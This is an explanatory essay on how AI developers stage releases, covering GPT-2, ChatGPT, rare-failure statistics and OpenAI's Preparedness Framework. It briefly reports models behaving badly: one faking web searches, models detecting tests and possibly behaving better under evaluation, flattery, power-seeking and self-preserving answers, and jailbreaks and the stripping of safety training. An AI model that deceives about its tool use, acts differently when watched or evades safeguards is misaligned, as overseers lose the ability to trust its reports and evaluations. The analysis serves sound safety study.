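# Releasing AI capabilities before they are ready: staged deployment and how developers decide

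## What it means to release an AI capability before it is ready

An AI developer releases a model or feature by making it available to anyone outside the company. A release usually involves a series of decisions about who gets access first, what they may do with it, when to let in more people, and when to stop. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often face these decisions over capabilities that work but that nobody yet trusts enough to give to everyone. Readiness is a judgment about a particular group of users, so the same model can be ready for fifty security researchers but not for the public. A capability is ready for a group when it is reliable enough for their purposes and its safeguards (the measures that prevent, detect or stop harmful use or behaviour) are strong enough.

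### Three ways of being unready

The capability may be unreliable. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), its text-generating model GPT-2 produced a reasonable passage only about half the time, even on familiar topics, and sometimes described fires burning under water.

A capability can also be unready because its safeguards do not work, even if the capability itself does. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often gave offensive replies, so they published the model without the final piece of code it needed to produce text. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains that this did not solve the problem, because users either could not generate text or found a substitute for the missing code online and had the full model.

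A release can also be premature when the model and its safeguards work fairly well but the people whom the capability affects have had no time to prepare. For instance, cheap, convincing machine-written text can reach newspapers and online platforms before they can recognise it.

More engineering can make a capability reliable, and adversarial testing can expose a weak safeguard, but work inside the company cannot prepare people who do not know the capability exists. They need warning and time, so a developer may hold back a model that has passed all of the developer's own tests.

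### The stages from internal use to open weights

Irene Solaiman and Toby Shevlane developed much of the scheme people now use to describe partial release. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Solaiman sorted the generative systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022 into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through a programming interface (API), downloadable, and fully open. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and study but harder for their developers to control.

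Shevlane asked what users receive when a developer releases a model. They may receive the model file, which they can copy and pass on, or only the ability to use the model remotely. Under structured access, the developer keeps the file and lets people use the model remotely, within limits. The developer then needs to control who may use the model and for what, and also to control modification and copying, since anyone who can retrain the model can remove the controls on use.

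In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and decides at each step whether to continue, wait or withdraw. A release gate is a check that the model must pass before the next step. Companies tend to describe their stages by who gets access. According to Google's account, quoted by Wan, Klyman and colleagues in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the company starts with internal testing, moves to trusted testers outside the company and then to a small portion of users, and may phase in countries and languages. It does further testing before it opens a product to people under 18.

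Internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model, comes first. The people exposed are the staff and, if the model can act on outside systems, anyone its actions affect. The company can log everything and switch the model off, but outsiders see very little. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that far less is known about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on release, and that some researchers suspect there is often almost no governance of it.

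The developer next gives access to outside testers, typically a handful of organisations working under an agreement. It learns from their reports and, if it hosts the model itself, from its logs. The developer can end the arrangement at will, which is convenient for it, but testers may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. For this reason, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board", in which a third party instead of the developer would choose who gets early access.

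Under trusted access, the group grows to include everyone whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. The size of these groups is mostly unknown. Of the thirteen developers that Wan and colleagues scored, only Amazon and IBM disclosed figures for specialised access. Because the developer knows who each user is, it can trace misuse to an account and close that account. But Solaiman points out that approved users can give others access by sharing a screen or a password or, if they have the model itself, by sending the file.

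A limited preview is a labelled early release to a restricted number of users, such as the paying subscribers in one country. The developer sees ordinary use for the first time, including uses that testers did not think of, and can still roll back the release by withdrawing the feature or restoring an earlier version. General availability opens the feature to any customer who accepts the terms. The number of users can then become very large. Wan and colleagues cite a Microsoft figure of 1.2 billion consumer users of AI within three years. The developer still hosts the model, so it can monitor, limit and withdraw it, but by then customers will have built their work around it and a rollback would disrupt that work.

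With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, for anyone to download. Any number of people can then use the model, and the developer can't see what they do with it. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) note that a host can monitor and throttle use, revoke access, and patch or retire the model after release, but that the developer loses all of these abilities for every downloaded copy. They also cite work in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. A safety test of the published model therefore reveals little about the versions others make from it. In exchange, outsiders can run the model privately, adapt it to neglected languages and study it in ways that hosted services don't allow.

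Exposure rises gradually across these stages, but developers mostly lose the ability to withdraw a model at a single point, when its weights leave their control. This can happen by accident. In 2022, Stability AI released a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion, planning to publish the weights later. Solaiman records that the weights leaked twelve days after the hosted release.

### GPT-2, the first well-known case

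OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. On February 14, 2019, the company announced the model but published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It withheld the training data, the training code and the larger models. It feared that people would use the larger models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure it was right. It conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model, but argued that withholding the weights would limit who could do so at first and give the field more time to discuss what to do.

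The larger versions followed over nine months: 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion on November 5. (OpenAI's early posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.) OpenAI staged the release by model size. Anyone could download each version once it came out, so the company could delay the next version but could not recall one it had already released.

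*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's full report on the release, describes how, between stages, the company watched online forums for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers. Four institutions studied the models, including the largest, which was still unreleased. Cornell University tested whether people believed the text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use the models, the University of Oregon tested for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could detect the output. For the May decision, OpenAI also considered how easy each model size was to use, how much demand there was for beneficial uses, and how soon others were likely to publish something similar.

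By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some shared its caution. Connor Leahy, then a student, withheld his replication, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of Grover, a similar model of their own. But later in August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter replication that cost roughly $50,000 in computing. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being hard to replicate, and that their own model was evidence that they were not. The dataset they built for it was still being downloaded close to 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

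The research partners' results could support either more caution or less. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had found GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, and said that results like this made it more cautious. (A person had picked out some of the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure overstates the credibility of the raw output.) In November Cornell's credibility scores were 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI was then more inclined to release the largest model because the last increase was so small. This reasoning is sound but limited, because OpenAI was comparing the new model only with the one already public. A developer that always reasons this way can make many small increases without ever asking whether the total increase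 is acceptable.

At the end of the staged release, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no instances of actual misuse. The Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. This was a serious limitation because careful misuse might have gone undetected. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, while the company had estimated in August that a working system would need to catch 99.9% or more.

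People still disagree about what to learn from the episode. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

### Who decides, and how much they disclose

In a large company, a product team usually proposes the launch and its date, safety reviewers test the model and make a recommendation, and executives decide. The board, if it takes part at all, oversees the process or hears an appeal. Outsiders can seldom tell which of these people could stop a launch. Only three of the thirteen developers in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer) disclosed how they organise the teams that build and deploy their main model. Often the company also sets the standard by which it judges itself. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with American aviation, where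 a federal regulator, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

The index is the best available count of what developers disclose about release. Wan and colleagues scored each company's flagship model, as of May 2025, on 100 items. Seven of the thirteen developers disclosed the stages of their release. Seven disclosed risk thresholds, the levels at which the company considers a risk low enough for normal use, high enough to need extra safety screening, or too high to accept. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI were among those that disclosed no thresholds. Only four developers published the results of pre-release risk evaluations at the time of release, and only three published any evaluation of how well their safeguards worked.

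These figures probably make the industry look better than it is. Ten of the 23 companies the researchers approached, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, declined or did not answer, so they received no score. The index also measures only disclosure, so a company earns the point for describing its stages whether or not it follows them.

### Five views

People disagree about what a developer should do with a capability that is unready in one of these ways. Some would release it early, in a modest form, and use what they learn to improve the next system, a policy known as iterative deployment. Others want the developer to wait until the model passes tests fixed in advance, and to add stronger safeguards once it crosses a capability threshold, a set level of dangerous ability. A middle course is to give the capability to selected users first, so that, for example, people who defend computer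 networks have it before attackers do. Advocates of wide release, often with open weights, ask who is harmed by the delay and why a few companies should choose who waits. Some people think no developer should make this decision alone, and want outside approval before release or an agreed slowdown that also binds competitors.

These camps disagree about facts as well as values, and the history of early releases is relevant to the factual questions. When a model spread false information, could its developer have known beforehand that it would? When a chatbot flatters or manipulates people, do they complain or rate it highly? Does a small trial limit the damage if the product is an agent, a system that takes actions on its own? Is a model any safer while only its developer uses it? Do companies keep to their release rules once a rival has released first?

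## The case for releasing early and learning from use

OpenAI is the best-known advocate of iterative deployment. It explained its reasons most fully in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), but it had argued for parts of the position since its early experience with GPT-3.

### OpenAI's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Tests before release cannot anticipate every way in which a system will fail or people will misuse it.
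2. Gradual exposure gives society time to adapt.
3. The harms of present systems are small enough to correct.
4. Progress is continuous, so lessons from one system carry over to the next.

If this is true, a developer that waits gives up information it can't get any other way, and later has to release a stronger system to people who have never used a weaker one. OpenAI concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

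The evidence about testing comes mostly from GPT-3. OpenAI began giving outside developers access in June 2020, starting with a private beta, and described the results in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). It had prepared for misleading political content and for malware generated by Codex, its programming model, among other dangers. It later stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. OpenAI had also capped the length of the text GPT-3 could produce, because past influence campaigns had relied on people writing long articles by hand. A pilot then showed that length limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater danger.

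This is good evidence that OpenAI's forecasts missed whole kinds of misuse. It is harder to say how far off the forecasts were, because the company gave no breakdown of the cases and spam is much easier to notice than careful propaganda.

OpenAI made the same point in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026): "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". It had paused internal use of a long-running model that misbehaved in ways its tests had missed. But the company learned this from limited, monitored use by its own staff, so the episode is better evidence for starting with a small stage than for releasing to the public.

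In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued for a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It said this would give people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. People could work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low", and developers would less often have only one chance to get something right. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI added that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before its public release, but that there was still "a limit to what we can learn in a lab".

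The premise about continuity came last, in 2025, when OpenAI wrote that it used to expect a single moment at which AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that were right, today's systems would be useful mainly as practice for that moment. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and on that view the best way to make the next system safe is to study the current one in use.

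The company still allows for holding some models back. In the same statement, it described lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. If a model's risks came to outweigh its benefits, OpenAI might limit it to trusted users, or release tools that the model had developed but not the model itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that sets its capability thresholds, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

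### ChatGPT as a research preview

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview". The chatbot ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) listed known faults. ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but false answers, could change its answer when a user rephrased the question, usually guessed at the meaning of an ambiguous request, and sometimes followed harmful instructions. The company said the false answers were hard to fix, partly because a more cautious model would decline questions it could answer correctly. It asked users to report problems, especially ones it didn't know about, and ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits.

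The launch of ChatGPT was a very pure form of iterative deployment, because OpenAI labelled the product as unfinished and said what it hoped to learn. But ChatGPT was open to the public from the first day, whereas GPT-3 had begun as a private beta. According to reporting that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days. Many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, hadn't realised that ChatGPT had launched.

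Although an office betting pool isn't an official forecast, nobody in it came within a factor of ten of the number of people exposed, one of the most basic facts about such an experiment. A developer that wants to learn at small scale has to cap the number of users, because a "preview" label doesn't limit demand.

### How large a trial must be

The premise that tests cannot anticipate every failure has a simple mathematical side. Suppose that a model fails in some particular way in a fraction *p* of conversations, and that each conversation is independent of the others. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore

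1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table gives this chance for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations and for a much rarer one.

| Conversations | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 failure | Average number of such failures | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 | 1% |
| 300,000 | 95% | 3 | 3% |
| 600,000 | 99.8% | 6 | 6% |
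| 1 billion | practically certain | 10,000 | practically certain |

If a failure occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, a team that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. A trial of 600,000 conversations will almost certainly reveal it, and a service that handles a billion conversations a day will produce it about 10,000 times a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) concludes that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent in deployment.

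Even a long run of tests without a failure can leave room for many failures in use. If *n* trials produce no failure, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which allows up to 300,000 failures a day on the billion-conversation service. After 600,000 clean conversations, it is 1 in 200,000, or 5,000 failures a day. To be 95% confident of no more than one failure a day, the developer would need about three billion clean conversations, or three days of the service's entire traffic.

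Safety researchers often run into this problem when they test for rare failures. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 runs of each model typically produced no failures. By the rule of three, that only puts the failure rate below about 0.15%, which wasn't precise enough to show whether further training on secure examples had made failures rarer.

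These numbers support OpenAI's claim that tests miss things, but they are a better argument for widening access slowly than for releasing to everyone at once. The failure happens about six times in the trial of 600,000 conversations, which is enough to find it, but thousands of times on the first day of a full launch. Whether six failures are acceptable depends on what the failure is. Six bad recipes would be acceptable, but six agents that each delete a company's database would not, and some failures are too serious to allow even once.

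The formula also assumes that someone notices each failure. If users and monitoring systems recognise only one failure in a hundred, the 1-in-100,000 failure becomes as hard to find as a 1-in-10-million one, and the chance that the large trial reveals it drops from over 99% to about 6%. So a developer that enlarges a trial without improving its monitoring may learn very little. The forecast also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) therefore multiplies the failure rate by the expected number of queries, then repeats the calculation with stricter and looser definitions.

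### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

If a developer could predict rare failures from a few hundred tests, it would have less need to discover them through release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to make such predictions in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. An ordinary test records whether a model's answer to a query was harmful. Jones and colleagues instead measured how likely each query was to produce the harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. A query that the model refuses nearly every time may still produce the harmful answer once in a thousand attempts, and a simple "pass" doesn't record that chance.

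Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers studied how the worst query gets worse as the number of queries grows. They converted each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). Under fairly general assumptions from extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums, the highest scores follow an approximately straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

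where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small test set and extended it. The point where S(ψ) equals 1/*n* is the forecast for the worst of *n* queries. With a test of 1,000 queries, for example, one can see how the risk grows from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1%, and then project it to the single worst query in 100,000.

In the main experiment, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, each meant to extract instructions for making the substance. They measured how likely several Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across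 all settings, 72% were that close, but a minority were so far off that the average error was about 50-fold. A simpler method, which assumed the scores followed a bell curve, had an average error of about 250-fold. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because a developer who thinks the risk is low is more likely to release the model.

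They also forecast the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 queries would succeed. This chance can be high even when no single query is likely to succeed. If 100,000 different queries each have a 1-in-50,000 chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 86%.

In a further experiment, Jones and colleagues forecast which standing instructions would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were accurate too, though a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it acts freely. The largest simulated deployments were also only about a thousand times the size of the tests, and real services are far larger. The researchers drew the test queries and the simulated deployment queries from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask as models improve, and attackers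 adapt.

A newer method from OpenAI deals with part of this problem by using real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about its tool use. After release, the researchers ran the same count on actual traffic to check the predictions. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026.

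Where a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those categories the simulation was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, which is close to chance. The researchers also found that conventional tests are easy to distinguish from real use, which is a reason to distrust them regardless of sample size. A detector built on GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, and mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests. A model that can tell the difference may behave better during a test.

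The simulation had one large miss. A model in the series had learned to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times higher. Most of this error seems to have come from differences between the simulated and the real environment, which engineers can probably reduce. A harder limit is that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million, as the authors point out. (The chance is about 10%.)

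This work weakens the argument that developers should release early because tests miss things. A developer with millions of existing users can now learn a good deal about its next chatbot before releasing it, by replaying past conversations. The method depends on someone having released an earlier chatbot, so it is partly a product of iterative deployment. Outsiders can use public conversations, with somewhat larger errors (2.4-fold on average, against 1.75-fold with OpenAI's own recent data). For a new kind of product, there may be no suitable conversations to replay.

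To estimate how often the rarest failures occur, researchers have turned to a statistical technique called importance sampling. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies it by deliberately making a model more likely to misbehave, collecting its failures, and weighting each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. The paper focuses on agents because, if a billion people run them continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure will recur. The technique can go wrong when the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that the original does, because the estimate then rests on a few cases with very large weights. ALE similarly amplifies a model's failures, measures them where they are common enough to count, and works back to the original rate.

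These methods are still immature. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding realistic examples of rare behaviour, found that no earlier training method beat the simple baseline of sampling until genuine examples turn up and then training a model to produce more of them. This baseline works only if one can find some genuine examples first, which is the difficulty with the rarest failures.

### Failures that a small stage misses

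Some failures stay hidden even in a trial that is large enough by the arithmetic above.

The number *n* is a count of conversations, so it doesn't reflect how long people have used a chatbot. A week-long trial with 100,000 users can produce 600,000 conversations, but it can't show what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot every evening for a year. Harm may also build up slowly without any single reply that a grader would mark as bad. One flattering answer is usually harmless, for example, so counting bad replies could miss the harm from an update like the flattering GPT-4o version that OpenAI rolled back in 2025. Williams and colleagues graded only the last reply in each conversation, so their method has the same weakness.

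Attackers are a different problem, because a careful developer keeps them out of its trial. *SCARCE* (2026) examines how likely a safety violation is when a fraction η of users is adversarial. As a simplified example, if attackers succeed at a rate *a* and ordinary users cause violations at a rate *b*, the overall rate is η*a* + (1 − η)*b*. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker, attacks succeed 10% of the time, and ordinary users cause no violations, the overall rate is 1 in 100,000, the same as in the table. But in a trial restricted to vetted users, η is close to zero, so even millions of conversations without a violation would provide almost no evidence about the public release. The rate also changes after release. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safeguards, thousands of others can copy it. A patient attacker may also keep a good jailbreak secret until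 access widens.

Other harms appear only when a large part of society uses the system. In 2022, OpenAI gave the example of fully automated copywriting, which can benefit the people who sell the copy but harm the information ecosystem. A thousand testers won't produce enough text to reveal that harm. At the time, the company also said it still lacked a good understanding of its models' net effect on jobs, almost two years after it began offering GPT-3 to developers.

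Longer trials and paid expert attacks on the model both help, but a developer has no comparable way to observe the effects of mass use before release. For those effects, the argument for early release depends on whether society can adapt as it goes and whether the developer can still correct the harm.

### Whether society adapts and harms stay small

ChatGPT is the obvious test of gradual exposure. OpenAI argued in 2023 that its releases had helped bring people into the debate about AI more effectively by giving them first-hand experience of the tools. This is plausible, since few legislators or teachers would have studied language models so closely if their constituents and students hadn't been using one.

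But a product that gains a million users in five days doesn't expose society gradually. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a response to the 2025 statement, objects that ChatGPT mainly acted as a "starting gun" for AI use and investment. If so, the release gave people early warning but also brought the next systems closer, and it isn't clear whether it left them more or less time to prepare. OpenAI itself had listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the risks of deployment. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can rerun the following years without ChatGPT.

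Early release also raises the question of consent. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, told *Fortune* that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". That seems too harsh for the people who chose to try a free chatbot whose announcement listed its faults, but it is fairer for those who never signed up and still receive the spam.

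The premise that present harms are small enough to correct was reasonable for GPT-3 and probably for the first ChatGPT, but it may not hold for later systems. OpenAI acknowledged this in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, writing that it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifted.

By 2026 that balance had shifted in at least one field. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described growing risks from more capable systems, citing early evidence about a forthcoming model, Astra, and a security incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face. *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, concluded that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems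 and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Later that month OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

A developer can withdraw a hosted model after an attack, but that doesn't undo the break-in. Learning from harm after release is therefore a poor plan for capabilities like this, and OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. Advocates of iterative deployment can fairly reply that the policy always allowed for this. But the developer then needs a way to recognise that the harms are no longer small before the public finds out, and experience with weaker models may not provide one.

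### The dispute over GPT-2

The argument about GPT-2 is over whether experience with weak models carries over to strong ones. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI used GPT-2 as an example of its old view that progress would come in sudden jumps. It wrote that it had treated the model with "outsized caution" because, on that view, the only way to learn was to practise on weak systems as if they were dangerous.

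Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. Brundage had helped develop iterative deployment. He took part in the discussions about releasing GPT-2 and is the first-named author of the 2022 post on the lessons of GPT-3. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he called the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and said it foreshadowed the policy. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and that none of its caution had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

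Brundage's larger worry was that if people concluded from GPT-2 that the cautious were wrong, the burden of proof would fall on anyone who wanted to delay a later model. They would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and without it the company would "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

OpenAI did not respond to *Fortune*'s request for comment, but the statement contains a partial answer. In it, the company wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it tries to develop safeguards even for risks that aren't yet causing harm. It did not say what evidence would persuade it to delay a launch, which was Brundage's question.

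Brundage has the better case on the history. In 2019 OpenAI justified its caution by the risk of misuse, and it watched for abuse between stages. The wording of its 2025 statement has also moved slightly in his direction, from "didn't release" GPT-2 in the version Mowshowitz quoted to "initially didn't release" on the current page. OpenAI is right that no serious harm from GPT-2 came to light. But a precaution can be sensible even when the danger turns out not to exist, and in February 2019 nobody knew what would happen if the model were released.

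Mowshowitz makes much the same point about hindsight, arguing that the purpose of a staged release is to test whether a model is harmless while the developer can still turn it off. (GPT-2 fits this only in part, since OpenAI couldn't recall the sizes it had already published.) He therefore distinguishes closed iterative deployment, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers, from open iterative deployment, in which it publishes the weights. A developer can be far more aggressive with closed deployment because it has better options if something goes wrong.

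His main objection is to the premise of continuity. Even if AI never leaps to AGI overnight, there can be what he calls phase changes between models, after which the old precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He thinks GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1, among others, may already have been such changes, and that the most important ones are still to come. Capabilities are growing exponentially, he argues, so a developer that waits to see harm before responding will be too late. He still supports releasing models for now, with proper precautions, as long as developers use the experience partly "to figure out when to stop".

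Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told *Fortune* that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would always differ so little from their predecessors.

The results from Williams and colleagues give some support to both sides. The previous model's rates of misbehaviour predicted GPT-5.4's about as well overall as the simulation did, because many of the rates had hardly changed. So lessons do carry over between frequent updates within one series. But the calculator trick, a kind of misbehaviour the researchers hadn't seen before, appeared in that same series, with GPT-5.1. They also warn against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work after a step-change in what models can do.

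OpenAI now seems less sure about continuity than it was in 2025. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It said such documents are hard to make rigorous partly because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". If each level brings new complexity, a developer can still learn from releasing its current model, but it needs separate evidence about the next one before anyone outside the company uses it.

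## The case for waiting until set tests and safeguards are passed

If a developer can't judge a much stronger model from its experience with the current one, it needs other evidence that the stronger model is ready. People who favour waiting want the developer to decide, long before it has a launch date, what evidence it will require and what it will do if that evidence is missing.

### Why set the conditions early

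By the time a model is nearly finished, its developer has spent a great deal of money on it and may know that a rival is about to launch something similar. Test results are usually mixed, and a developer under this pressure can easily find reasons to discount a bad one, such as that the test was unrealistic or that the safeguard will be better next month. A promise made a year earlier to wait until set tests are passed is harder to explain away. The developer didn't know then which launch it would delay, and once the promise is public, anyone can compare it with what the company does.

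An early promise also gives engineers a target. If a company promises not to release a model with some dangerous ability until the model can resist jailbreaks, it has a reason to build the defences before the model arrives. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes this kind of "forcing function" as one of the policy's past successes. Company frameworks of this kind have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

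Even OpenAI, which prefers to learn from how its models are used, sets conditions in advance for a few dangers. It wrote in a footnote to its Preparedness Framework that new risks of severe harm may call for safeguards against harms "that have never been realized".

### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI published the first version of the framework in December 2023 and the current one in April 2025. The procedure begins with a choice of which dangers to track. OpenAI tracks a danger only if AI could plausibly cause severe harm through it, tests can measure the ability involved, and people could not have done the same thing with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. (The 2025 update took persuasion off the list, leaving OpenAI to deal with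 it through terms of service and monitoring, as Fortune (2025) reported.)

Each of the three remaining categories has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without a person |
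| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without a person, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, or for several months makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 |

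Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity must have strong enough safeguards before release, while one that reaches High in self-improvement needs only tighter security. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. But in 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, and it promised to "halt further development" of any such model until it had.

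Before a release, OpenAI tests what a determined attacker could get out of the model. It uses the strongest settings and a version that almost never refuses, and it treats the result as a minimum because users may later find better methods. OpenAI runs automated tests first. For each test, it sets an indicative threshold in advance, which is a score at which the model may have crossed a capability threshold. It can then add slower work, such as laboratory studies and tests by outside experts.

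OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its September 2026 model, describes four tests of practical laboratory knowledge used to check for the High level in biology. Astra scored 56% on 322 virology questions, above the indicative threshold of 31%, which is about what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. It scored 41% on questions about faulty lab protocols, below the threshold of 54%. On a third test, it scored 63% against a threshold of 80%, but 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which it does to avoid underestimating a model that could have answered. Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High.

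Staff put results like these in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different parts of the company. The group may decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for more research. It also considers how good the tests were, so the scores don't automatically determine its decision.

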